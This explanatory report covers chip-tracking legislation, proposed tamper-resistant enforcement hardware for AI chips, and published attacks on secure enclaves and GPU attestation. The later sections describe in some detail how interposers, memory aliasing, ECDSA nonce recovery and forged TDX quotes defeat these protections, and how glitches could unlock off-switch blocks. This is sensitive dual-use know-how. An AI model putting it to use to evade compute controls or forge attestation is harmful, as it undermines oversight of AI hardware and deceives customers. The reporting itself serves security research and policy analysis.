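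Petrie claims only that the firmware version could partially solve the problem. He argues that starting with it could speed up a more secure hardware version later, since both need the same legal requirements and approval process. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends location reporting and periodic authorisation. It presents them as a supplement to export controls that would reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, and says that firmware measures are not meant to give perfect security. That may be enough against ordinary smugglers, most of whom would have to hire someone who could defeat a signature check. It may not be enough against a state laboratory, which needs to find a method only once and can then use it on every chip it gets.

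### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that version covered chips in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, the categories for high-performance AI chips and the computers that contain them. These chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

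The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Rehman is a blogger who says she has no experience in law, so her quotations are more reliable than her interpretation. The committee's text defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and its examples include periodic on-site audits. Infobae, an Argentine news site, lists sworn company statements among the acceptable methods, alongside inspections and signals from the chip. The Commerce Department would choose among the methods, so the bill could become law without any chip having to respond to signals from a landmark.

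The committee also lengthened the deadlines:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
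| Duty to require stronger mechanisms | The Secretary "shall" | The Secretary "may", within 2 years of the assessment |

If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027 and the stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. Commerce could move faster, and Rehman urges readers to press it to do so. The first requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and covers only techniques feasible on the day of enactment. The clause does not specify what kind of attacker the mechanism must withstand.

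The reporting rule would require a report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for checking and repairs. An owner who slowed the replies or unplugged the chip would therefore trigger a report, but so would an honest data centre with a bad connection. If landmarks were sparse, officials might receive many reports about honest data centres.

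### Whether the mandate is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the requirements in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

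Foster has a stake in the matter and there is no document to check him against, but his account is plausible. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The center also objects to the trade associations' demand that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, because nobody can validate it at that scale without first deploying it.

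The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nvidia could very likely write software that makes its GPUs reply to landmarks, and the H100 demonstrations support Foster on that point. But an engineer's "of course" in a meeting about tracking does not show that the replies would stay trustworthy if the owner could tamper with the GPU in a laboratory.

Another objection concerns security for lawful owners. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, raises this concern in its subtitle, *Building an Attack Surface*, and complains that attaching the bill to the annual defence legislation is inhibiting debate. The risk would depend on the mechanism. Software that signs a random number gives an intruder little to exploit beyond the chip's location, while a licence check gives an intruder a way to shut down a data centre.

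### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, for customers who want to monitor their GPUs across several data centres. Nvidia described it to Tom's Hardware as a "customer-installed software agent" that uses the GPUs' telemetry to check their health, integrity and inventory. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

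On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that certain specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States will have to use it to verify which chips they have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On the estimate Tavenner cites, that is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025.

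The tool is a program on the customer's own computer, so a dishonest customer can change what it reports. Signatures from the GPU's own key would make the chip's identity much harder to fake, and timed replies to outside landmarks would do the same for its location. Even without these checks, the tool can be useful because a large cloud company has a reputation and a supply of future chips to lose, but a shell company that plans to vanish after one shipment does not. Nvidia's announcement covers only some cloud providers.

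### Where the law stood in December 2026

By November, the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It also included two related bills, one on congressional oversight of chip exports and one on chipmaking equipment. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the provisions in the final text. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

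Support had grown quickly that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, trace this to reports about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

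On 3 December the bills were still pending, and negotiators were due to release the final text later that month. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that there was as much as a 65 per cent chance of at least a couple of the measures passing. This was a campaigner's guess, and it was not specific to the Chip Security Act.

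Even if it passes, the Act would let officials locate a chip but not switch it off. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that his bill would have regulators write rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting. He now plans to introduce the licensing part as a separate bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and make each processor verify its licence before going online. To keep using a smuggled chip, its owner would then have to defeat the check on the chip itself, whereas under the current bill it might be enough to ignore the landmarks.

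## New enforcement hardware proposed for AI chips, compared with Clipper

A firmware licence relies on protections that Nvidia designed for cloud customers. Three proposals would instead add hardware meant to resist tampering by the chip's owner: a hardened security module, a sealed enclosure with a supervising processor, and thousands of small locks spread through the chip's circuits. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 governance mechanisms and classed such hardware as technically plausible but without working prototypes.

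### The CNAS security module

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check for valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules require it, a current operating licence issued for that chip. If a check failed, the module would block the chip from working.

This would make updates compulsory, which a firmware licence on an existing chip cannot do. A manufacturer that found a flaw could require everyone who wanted to keep using their chips to install the fix, unless the flaw was in the module's boot ROM.

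CNAS distinguishes settings that are minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A covert adversary tampers only if nobody is likely to notice, while an open one does not hide its violations. CNAS suggests starting with firmware, then making chips tamper-evident for places that inspectors can visit, and working towards full "tamper-proofing" in later generations. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work, mostly on hardware security.

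CNAS says existing technologies "need to be hardened before they can be relied upon in adversarial settings", and it recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of today's AI chips. CNAS mainly specifies what the module should do, and leaves for later the work of making the hardware resist an owner with a laboratory.

### FlexHEG: a supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

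FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would seal an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) places this processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect all data and instructions passing between them. It could block work that breaks a rule, or sign a statement that the chip had followed one. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report.

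The processor could, for example, enforce a limit on the size of training runs. Developers spread a large run over thousands of chips, so no single chip's counter gives the total. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that each processor attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation produced it. Processors that receive those results would add up the receipts and block any step that would take the total past the limit. The developer could then prove that a model stayed under the limit without revealing the exact figure. Changing the rules would require signatures from an agreed number of parties, such as several governments, and a chip that went too long without an update would stop working.

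The enclosure protects all this from the owner. A fine conductor winds through its wall, and a circuit continuously measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if someone drills or cuts the wall. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. If any sensor is triggered, the device erases its keys and can no longer sign statements. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example by permanently setting thousands of one-time switches called antifuses. A battery keeps the sensors running when the device is unplugged. In the 2024 design, losing battery power also triggers the tamper response, so a flat battery could destroy a working chip.

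AI chips are difficult to seal in an enclosure because they give off so much heat. The 2024 report calculates that if 700 watts passed from an 820-square-millimetre chip through a copper wall two centimetres thick, the chip would be 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Some newer chips give off up to 1,200 watts. Encrypting everything a chip sends over its fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic would take another 11 per cent.

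Repairs are also a problem for tamper-resistant enclosures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's report of 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If an enclosure holds a single chip, technicians can replace the whole unit. A larger enclosure is quicker to design, but it needs spare chips inside because it is meant to stay sealed, and an attacker who gets in reaches all the chips at once.

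### What flexHEG's designers expect of a state attacker

An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), called it essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. It also predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. One prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, which is far less than a sealed enclosure that destroys its contents if someone tampers with it.

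The claims about enclosures became weaker within a year, much as the NSA's claims about the Clipper chip had. Later in August 2024, Petrie and colleagues said it was unclear whether states could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne concluded that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", though they could not estimate the cost per device. The companion report, published the same month, still called for enclosures that "could resist even highly-motivated nation states", but acknowledged that "early versions may need to compromise on security".

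The two positions are consistent only if flexHEG enclosures turn out much better than anything on sale, or if the security standard is lowered. Petrie and Aarne do lower it, arguing that a system is secure enough when cheating isn't worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances". They think tamper evidence with inspections would be sufficient for a treaty in which each side wants to catch the other cheating. A country that openly abandons a treaty is a much harder case. They expect it could assign thousands of specialists to the problem and then set up a process to disable the mechanism in one device after another.

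States might also help design and manufacture flexHEG, because otherwise they would have little reason to trust it, but their involvement would give them a chance to plant weaknesses. A separate guarantee processor is easier to audit than Nvidia's proprietary chip, but anyone who intercepted the AI chips before assembly could use them without it. Cryptographically pairing each AI chip with its guarantee processor, so that the chip cannot run alone, could prevent this.

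### How the embedded off-switch works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits called security blocks throughout the AI chip, with no enclosure or single supervisor. Each block controls a simple piece of logic that the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right, and allows it to work only if the block has recently received permission. Petrie chose this arrangement, known as a dead man's switch, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room.

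When the chip powers on, every block's usage allowance is zero. Each block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number meant for use only once. An ordinary controller on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner passes them to the authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of countries. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key. The licences come back by the same route, and each block checks its own licence against a public key the manufacturer built into the circuit.

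A valid licence adds a fixed amount to the block's allowance, and every operation subtracts one. If the logic behind a block performs a billion operations a second, a licence for one day of continuous work would add 86.4 trillion to the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic behind it and the chip's calculations go wrong. Nothing outside the block has to be trustworthy, including the controller that carries the messages, because a false or altered licence fails the signature check.

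The random nonce also removes the need for the secure memory that a firmware licence relies on. A block can lose all its stored data when the power goes off, since an old licence will not match the next nonce. But this also prevents the owner from stockpiling licences. Petrie suggests making licences last for days so that a data centre can keep running through a network outage, but this helps only while the power stays on. After a power cut, every block would start again at zero and need a new licence, which someone might have to bring in on a storage device.

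The circuits are small. A compact design for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random number generator needs about 70 more. Petrie rounds this to 40,000 per block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent of the chip

Petrie also calculates the chance that a new nonce matches one that already has a licence. He assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day for each block over five years. He gives the total as 36 trillion licences, but these figures multiply to 3.65 trillion; his total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. With 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, the chance of a match is about 1 in 10²⁶ on the corrected figure and 1 in 10²⁵ on Petrie's, so his conclusion holds.

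Because the blocks are part of the chip, the design cannot be added to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into AI chips would displace older chips at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

### Whether an attacker must defeat every block

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to defeat a computer system's defenses. Petrie argues that the off-switch reverses this, because an attacker would have to get past "every single security block" without damaging the chip, but a page later he says the attacker must disable "the majority". The difference matters because chipmakers routinely sell processors with some faulty cores switched off. If each block controls part of one core, an attacker who frees half the cores may get half the chip's computing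 power. If the blocks control routes that all the cores share, a few locked blocks could make the whole chip unusable.

He mainly aims to stop "a well-funded, non-state entity", such as a secret project with $1 billion trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips. The design looks strong against a group that attacks the blocks one at a time. Ten thousand chips with 10,000 blocks each have 100 million blocks, so the budget is $10 per block. The attacker would have to alter circuits finer than common editing machines can resolve, next to logic the chip needs. Reading the chip's contents doesn't help, because the main version of the block holds only a public key. Ansari also considers editing thousands of chips individually economically implausible, even for a state.

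That argument depends on the blocks failing independently, but they have several things in common, most obviously their design. If the signature-checking circuit contains a logical error, the same attack opens every block on every chip, which makes it a class break. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, so that an error in one kind leaves the others locked. These alternatives also have weaknesses. Blocks that use symmetric encryption, in which the chip and the authoriser share a key, put secrets back on the chip. Blocks that count licences instead of generating random numbers must write to antifuses, and he expects several blocks to share the high-voltage source needed for writing.

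The blocks also share a power supply and clock signals, or at least use connected ones. Petrie says glitches are unreliable and would have to succeed against thousands of separate circuits, but an attacker would not need to unlock all the circuits at once. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a disturbance across the whole chip made each block accept a false licence one time in a hundred. A block that accepted one would keep its allowance while the chip sat idle, so the attacker could try again on the rest. After 1,000 attempts on a chip with 10,000 blocks, the expected number still locked would be 10,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.4. Petrie also proposes random timing and detectors that reset the allowance when they sense a glitch. The design's resistance to glitches would therefore depend much more on those detectors than on the number of blocks.

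Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for such defences, but even if the defences made each block four times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2 per cent of an H100. Some of the defences Ansari has in mind, such as random masking, hide secret keys from side-channel attacks. A circuit that checks signatures with a public key doesn't need these because it holds no secret key. This reasoning does not apply to glitch detectors, and nobody has published a test of a complete block that includes them.

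An attacker might also avoid the blocks by rewriting a program to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie would have auditors check the layout to ensure that several blocks guard every path for calculations and data. The auditors would need the full design of a commercial AI chip, which manufacturers keep secret.

As with a firmware licence, a thief who stole the authoriser's private key would not need to attack the chip. The manufacturer could not replace the matching public key on chips already sold, because it is fixed in the circuit. Petrie suggests dividing control of the private key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. But he assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licences a day, so the authoriser would have to sign about 23,000 licences every second. It therefore could not keep the key locked in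 a vault, as the issuer of a monthly licence could.

In Petrie's "ambitious threat model," a state openly tries to unlock chips it holds. He notes that such a state may have helped make the chip and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography. Ansari thinks a back door planted during design or manufacture is the more serious danger from states, since it would affect a whole production run. Petrie's countermeasure is to take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits.

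### What changes from Clipper

The off-switch avoids Clipper's main weakness, the secrets shared by every chip, because it controls what a chip does and, in the main version, holds nothing worth extracting. It also checks permission much more strictly, since forging a licence would require breaking a standard signature scheme, while Blaze could satisfy Clipper's checksum by guessing.

FlexHEG shares more of Clipper's problem. Each device has its own private key, so one stolen key exposes that device's statements and perhaps some of its neighbours' traffic. But FlexHEG's designers also want it to hold encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. If an attacker opened one enclosure and copied the weights, no later repair could make them secret again.

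Publishing the design is also only a partial improvement on Clipper. FlexHEG's designers want it to be open source so that rival states can check it for back doors, whereas the NSA classified Skipjack. But Petrie and Aarne observe that makers of the best enclosures reveal little about their sensors, because secrecy is common practice in hardware security. Publishing an enclosure's full design would help a state laboratory work out how to defeat it.

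Unlike Clipper, the new designs also let the authorities stop the hardware from working. If an authoriser lost every copy of an off-switch key, all the chips that depended on it would stop permanently. Losing the escrowed Clipper keys would have prevented the police from listening in, but the telephones would have kept working.

| | Clipper | CNAS module | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
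| What must stay secret | Skipjack, the family key and each chip's unit key | The licence issuer's signing key, and each chip's identity key if it has to prove its state | Each device's private key, any protected model weights, and the keys that approve updates | The authoriser's signing key; nothing on the chip in the main version |
| Can the design be published? | No, the policy relied on a secret cipher | Yes, if licences use public-key signatures | Yes for the processor; doubtful for the enclosure's sensors | Yes |
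| Who holds the device | Anyone who bought a secure telephone | Data-centre operators, including some in countries where smuggling is likely | AI developers and states, including rivals under a treaty | Any chip owner, including a smuggler |
| What it must enforce | Every encrypted call carries a valid access field for the police | The chip runs only with current firmware and, where required, a licence | Rules that can change, such as a limit on training | The chip works only with recent permission |
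| What an attacker gains from one break | Skipjack and the family key, after opening perhaps a few chips | Use of one chip, or of every chip if the flaw is in the shared design | Use of the chips in one enclosure, false statements in their name, and any weights inside | Almost nothing from one block; use of one chip if enough blocks fail; every chip with the matching public key if the signing key leaks |

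## Attacks on secure enclaves and GPU attestation by whoever holds the server

Manufacturers have not yet built the sealed enclosures and off-switches that these proposals describe, so nobody can test them. Secure enclaves in server processors, however, have been on sale for years, and researchers have broken them repeatedly. Those breaks directly affect AI chips such as the H100, whose confidential mode needs an enclave on the server's CPU (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*).

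Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel and AMD designed these three enclave products on the assumption that an attacker may control the server's operating system.

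### How one key vouches for an enclave

Suppose a customer wants to send confidential data to an SGX enclave on someone else's server. The processor hashes the enclave's code and passes the hash to the quoting enclave, a small program that Intel wrote. The quoting enclave uses an attestation key to sign the hash and a random number from the customer, producing a signed statement called a quote.

The quoting enclave creates its attestation key on the server, so the customer has no reason yet to trust the key. A second Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, certifies the attestation key with its own Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and Intel issues a certificate for the PCK. The customer checks the quote against the attestation key, the attestation key against the PCK, and the PCK against Intel's certificate.

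The PCK ties this chain to a physical machine. According to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021), a server with one processor derives its PCK from a root key in the processor's fuses. Intel keeps a copy of the root key, so it can derive the same PCK and certify it. Servers with several processors generate a shared root key in the field and register it with Intel. The PCK also depends on the version of the security firmware, and Intel publishes a list of current versions. A machine with all the updates gets the status "UpToDate".

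TDX quotes cover a virtual machine instead of a program, but they depend on the same Provisioning Certification Enclave. Anyone who obtains a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) can create an attestation key, certify it, and sign a quote for any program, on any computer.

### Attacks by software alone, 2018 to 2022

The best-known early attacks on SGX did not involve touching the hardware.

| Attack | What failed | What leaked | Physical access? |
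|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | The processor briefly used protected data while working ahead on instructions that it later discarded | Enclave data, including the attestation key | No |
| Plundervolt (2020) | Privileged software could lower the processor's voltage until calculations in the enclave went wrong | Encryption keys in use inside enclaves | No |
| SGAxe (2020) | Data leaked as the processor moved it out of its fastest cache | Attestation keys, from a fully updated machine | No |
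| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Registers of the interrupt controller returned stale data left over from other work | Enclave data, including attestation keys | No, but it needed administrator rights |

Intel responded with updates to microcode (the processor's built-in low-level instructions) and changes to settings and software. A customer could then refuse any machine without the updates. But new flaws kept appearing. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists Downfall (against SGX) and CacheWarp (against SEV-SNP) in 2023, and TDXdown and Heckler (both against TDX) in 2024.

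Updates could fix those flaws because the flaws lay in how the processor handled data internally. The next group of attacks targeted data on its way to main memory, and updates could do much less to stop them.

### Why Intel weakened its memory encryption

A server's main memory sits on removable modules outside the processor. An enclave's data travels between the two over a set of wires called the memory bus, so the processor encrypts the data before sending it out.

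The first version of SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, did this with a version number that changed at every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the scheme as

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(address, version)

where AES is a standard cipher that uses a secret key held in the processor, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. If an enclave wrote the same value to the same address twice, the version number changed and so did the ciphertext. The processor also stored a keyed checksum to detect altered data. An attacker might try to restore an old piece of memory along with its old checksum and version number, which is called a replay attack. To stop this, the processor kept a tree of counters over the protected memory and held the top of the tree inside the chip, where the attacker could not restore it.

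The tree scaled poorly to servers. Johnson and colleagues explain that each added level multiplies the memory it can protect by eight. Sources differ on whether the early design could encrypt 256 or 512 megabytes, but server enclaves needed about a terabyte. Starting from 256 megabytes, the tree would have needed four more levels (256 MB × 8⁴ = 1 TB) unless Intel stored many more counters on the chip. The tree itself takes up memory, and the processor may have to read several levels from memory to check one piece of data.

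Intel therefore removed the tree and the version numbers from its server design. The replacement, AES-XTS, encrypts each value using only the key and the address:

ciphertext = AES-XTS(plaintext, address)

This encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose an enclave repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address. Someone watching the bus cannot decrypt either word but can see the same two ciphertexts recur. If they learn that the enclave wrote "yes" on one occasion, they can recognise every later "yes" at that address.

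Intel disclosed this in a table comparing the two designs, where Johnson and colleagues list integrity and anti-replay protection against hardware attacks as present in the original and absent in the server version. They add that the new encryption helps only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. That includes a thief who pulls out a memory module, but not the server's owner, who can watch the ciphertext for as long as the machine runs.

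### Two addresses for one place in memory

An attacker can exploit the missing protection by altering where data goes. Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor. In BadRAM, published in December 2024, researchers changed that chip to report twice the true size, according to SecurityWeek. The processor then used addresses that did not really exist, and two different addresses reached the same location, which is called aliasing.

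SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each piece of memory and uses it to block unauthorized access. With an alias, a second address for the same memory, the researchers could reach protected memory, replay old ciphertext and alter the ownership table. They also broke SEV-SNP's attestation. The equipment cost less than $10.

AMD treated BadRAM as a security flaw and rated it medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10, in its bulletin *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. According to the bulletin, AMD could not dismiss it as a purely physical attack because someone with full control of the operating system might be able to do the same thing on a server with a non-compliant memory module. AMD added a check for memory aliases when the server starts, and Intel's server design already had one.

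Battering RAM, published in 2025 by a team centred on KU Leuven in Belgium, defeated the start-up checks. The researchers built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory and can alter the signals between them. KU Leuven says the board costs less than 50 euros. It behaved normally while the server started, then created the aliases.

Johnson and colleagues had identified this weak point in 2021. They wrote that no hardware could be added to detect at runtime when two protected addresses led to the same memory location, so trusted firmware checked for these aliases only at start-up. They also noted that all SGX enclaves on a machine share one encryption key. An attacker's enclave could therefore read another enclave's memory through an alias and have the processor decrypt it. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM gained arbitrary read and write access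 to SGX-protected memory.

### Reading a key off the memory bus

WireTap, also published in 2025, used a passive interposer, which read memory traffic without altering it. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University matched recurring ciphertexts to their plaintext values and used the matches to extract attestation keys. Both WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory. Goodin (2025) reported in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the WireTap team's next attack, TEE.fail, worked with DDR5, the memory in current servers.

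In the conference poster *TEE.fail*, which summarises their work, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research put the cost of a memory-bus setup at around $170,000. They trace the figure to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), by Lee, Jung and colleagues, who watched the unencrypted addresses on the bus to learn which memory locations an enclave used. Chuang and colleagues built their own interposer for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals.

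The researchers' equipment could watch only one memory channel, although Intel requires at least 16 DDR5 channers before SGX or TDX will turn on. They modified the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the channel they were watching. They also had to control the timing of the enclave's work. Both steps require full control of the server's software, which the server's owner has by default.

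The target was the Provisioning Certification Enclave. It signs with ECDSA, a standard signature method, which uses a new secret number for every signature. If k is that number, d the private key, h a hash of the message, and r and s the two halves of the signature, then

s = (h + r × d) / k

with all arithmetic done modulo a large public number. Anyone who sees a signature knows h, r and s. Learning k as well leaves only one unknown:

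d = (s × k − h) / r

The signing program works through k a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it copies one value from a small precomputed table into memory. If the groups were four bits long, the table would have 16 entries and a 256-bit k would have 64 groups. Programmers write the code this way so that its timing reveals nothing about k. But because the encryption was deterministic, Chuang and colleagues could match the ciphertext of each copied value to a table entry and recover k group by group, so one signing operation was enough to leak a key.

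The researchers attacked machines with the status "UpToDate", which a customer following Intel's rules would have trusted. They used the PCK to certify their own attestation keys, then signed false SGX and TDX quotes without using an enclave. They believe this was the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a TDX machine with that status. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 series as affected.

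BuilderNet, a network of operators who assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX so that users need not trust the operators. A dishonest operator with a false attestation quote could extract the network's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users' confidential orders without detection.

Protecting the attestation keys better would solve only part of the problem. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain service that runs private contracts inside SGX. Every node that validates its transactions holds the same master key in an enclave. Instead of the PCK, they extracted a different key from one node's enclave, which gave them the network's master key. Clipper's family key had the same weakness, because every chip shared it.

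AMD's newest server processors, based on Zen 5, prevent a malicious host from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext through software. This did not stop TEE.fail, which used an interposer to read the ciphertext from the wires. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine.

### Forging AMD's reports without touching the server

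Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. AMD had designed these processors to survive a flaw in old firmware. The chip starts with a secret root seed in its fuses and hashes it repeatedly to produce the seed for the signing key. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255, and newer versions get fewer hashes:

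seed for version v = root seed hashed (255 − v) times

Firmware version 20, for example, receives a seed hashed 235 times, and version 21 receives one hashed 234 times. Version 21 can hash its seed once more to get version 20's, but version 20 cannot get version 21's because a hash cannot be reversed. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as if the server were up to date.

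The design depends on nobody learning the root seed. Shen and Qin first exploited a flaw in how the boot ROM decrypts firmware, which let them run their own code on the processor's security controller. AMD had mentioned the flaw in a 2021 security bulletin without technical detail. They then found that AMD had protected the critical fuses against reading but not properly against writing, and used that gap to recover the root seed. With it, they could forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

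An attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, but not an interposer or a soldering iron. Under AMD's security model, SEV-SNP should withstand an attacker with that much control. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and later EPYC generations may have different fuse protections. They released the code for the whole attack, so the next attacker would not need to repeat their research.

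### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

A customer who wants to run an AI model confidentially needs to verify both the CPU and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the setup on Nvidia's newer chips. The customer checks a TDX quote for the virtual machine and an Nvidia report for the GPU, and traffic between the two processors is encrypted.

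Chuang and colleagues tested this arrangement with dstack, a tool for running applications in TDX that also supports Nvidia's confidential mode. They ran the applications with no enclave protection and signed a false TDX quote as evidence that a protected virtual machine was running. They said they did not own a GPU, and they presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. A real GPU had signed that report with its own key, and the signatures traced back to Nvidia. The checks passed, although the GPU in the report was not doing the work.

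Goodin explains that Nvidia's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. In an uncompromised system, software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU and sets up the encrypted link to it. The customer trusts that the GPU and the virtual machine belong together because the TDX quote shows that this software is genuine. Once the researchers could forge the quote, nothing else connected the GPU's report to the machine running the customer's work.

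The attack broke the CPU's part of the proof and used the GPU's part unchanged, which misled customers about where and how their work was running. The researchers did not open a GPU, extract its Device Identity Key or read its memory. A borrowed report identifies the GPU that signed it, so this method cannot make one GPU pass for another.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) lists dependence on a trusted CPU as a structural limitation of the H100. A stronger link between the CPU and GPU attestation reports would stop someone from borrowing a stranger's GPU. It would do less against an owner with plenty of genuine GPUs, who could attach one to a server whose CPU quote is false.

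### What memory inside the package changes

The $1,000 interposer method does not work on an H100's main memory. An interposer fits between a memory module and its slot, but the H100's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package and probe very fine wiring.

If someone did open the GPU package, the data in its memory would be easier to read than a server's. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia does not encrypt this memory while the chip runs, so an attacker who reached the wiring could read the data without a dictionary of ciphertexts. A firewall inside the chip blocks access to a protected region, which can cover about 90 per cent of the memory. Nvidia left out encryption because its threat model excludes opening the package.

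Data also leaves the GPU over an encrypted link to the CPU, but the CPU's end of that link is in a virtual machine whose memory an attacker can monitor with an interposer. Nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers the link's keys this way, though TEE.fail did recover other keys from the memory of protected virtual machines.

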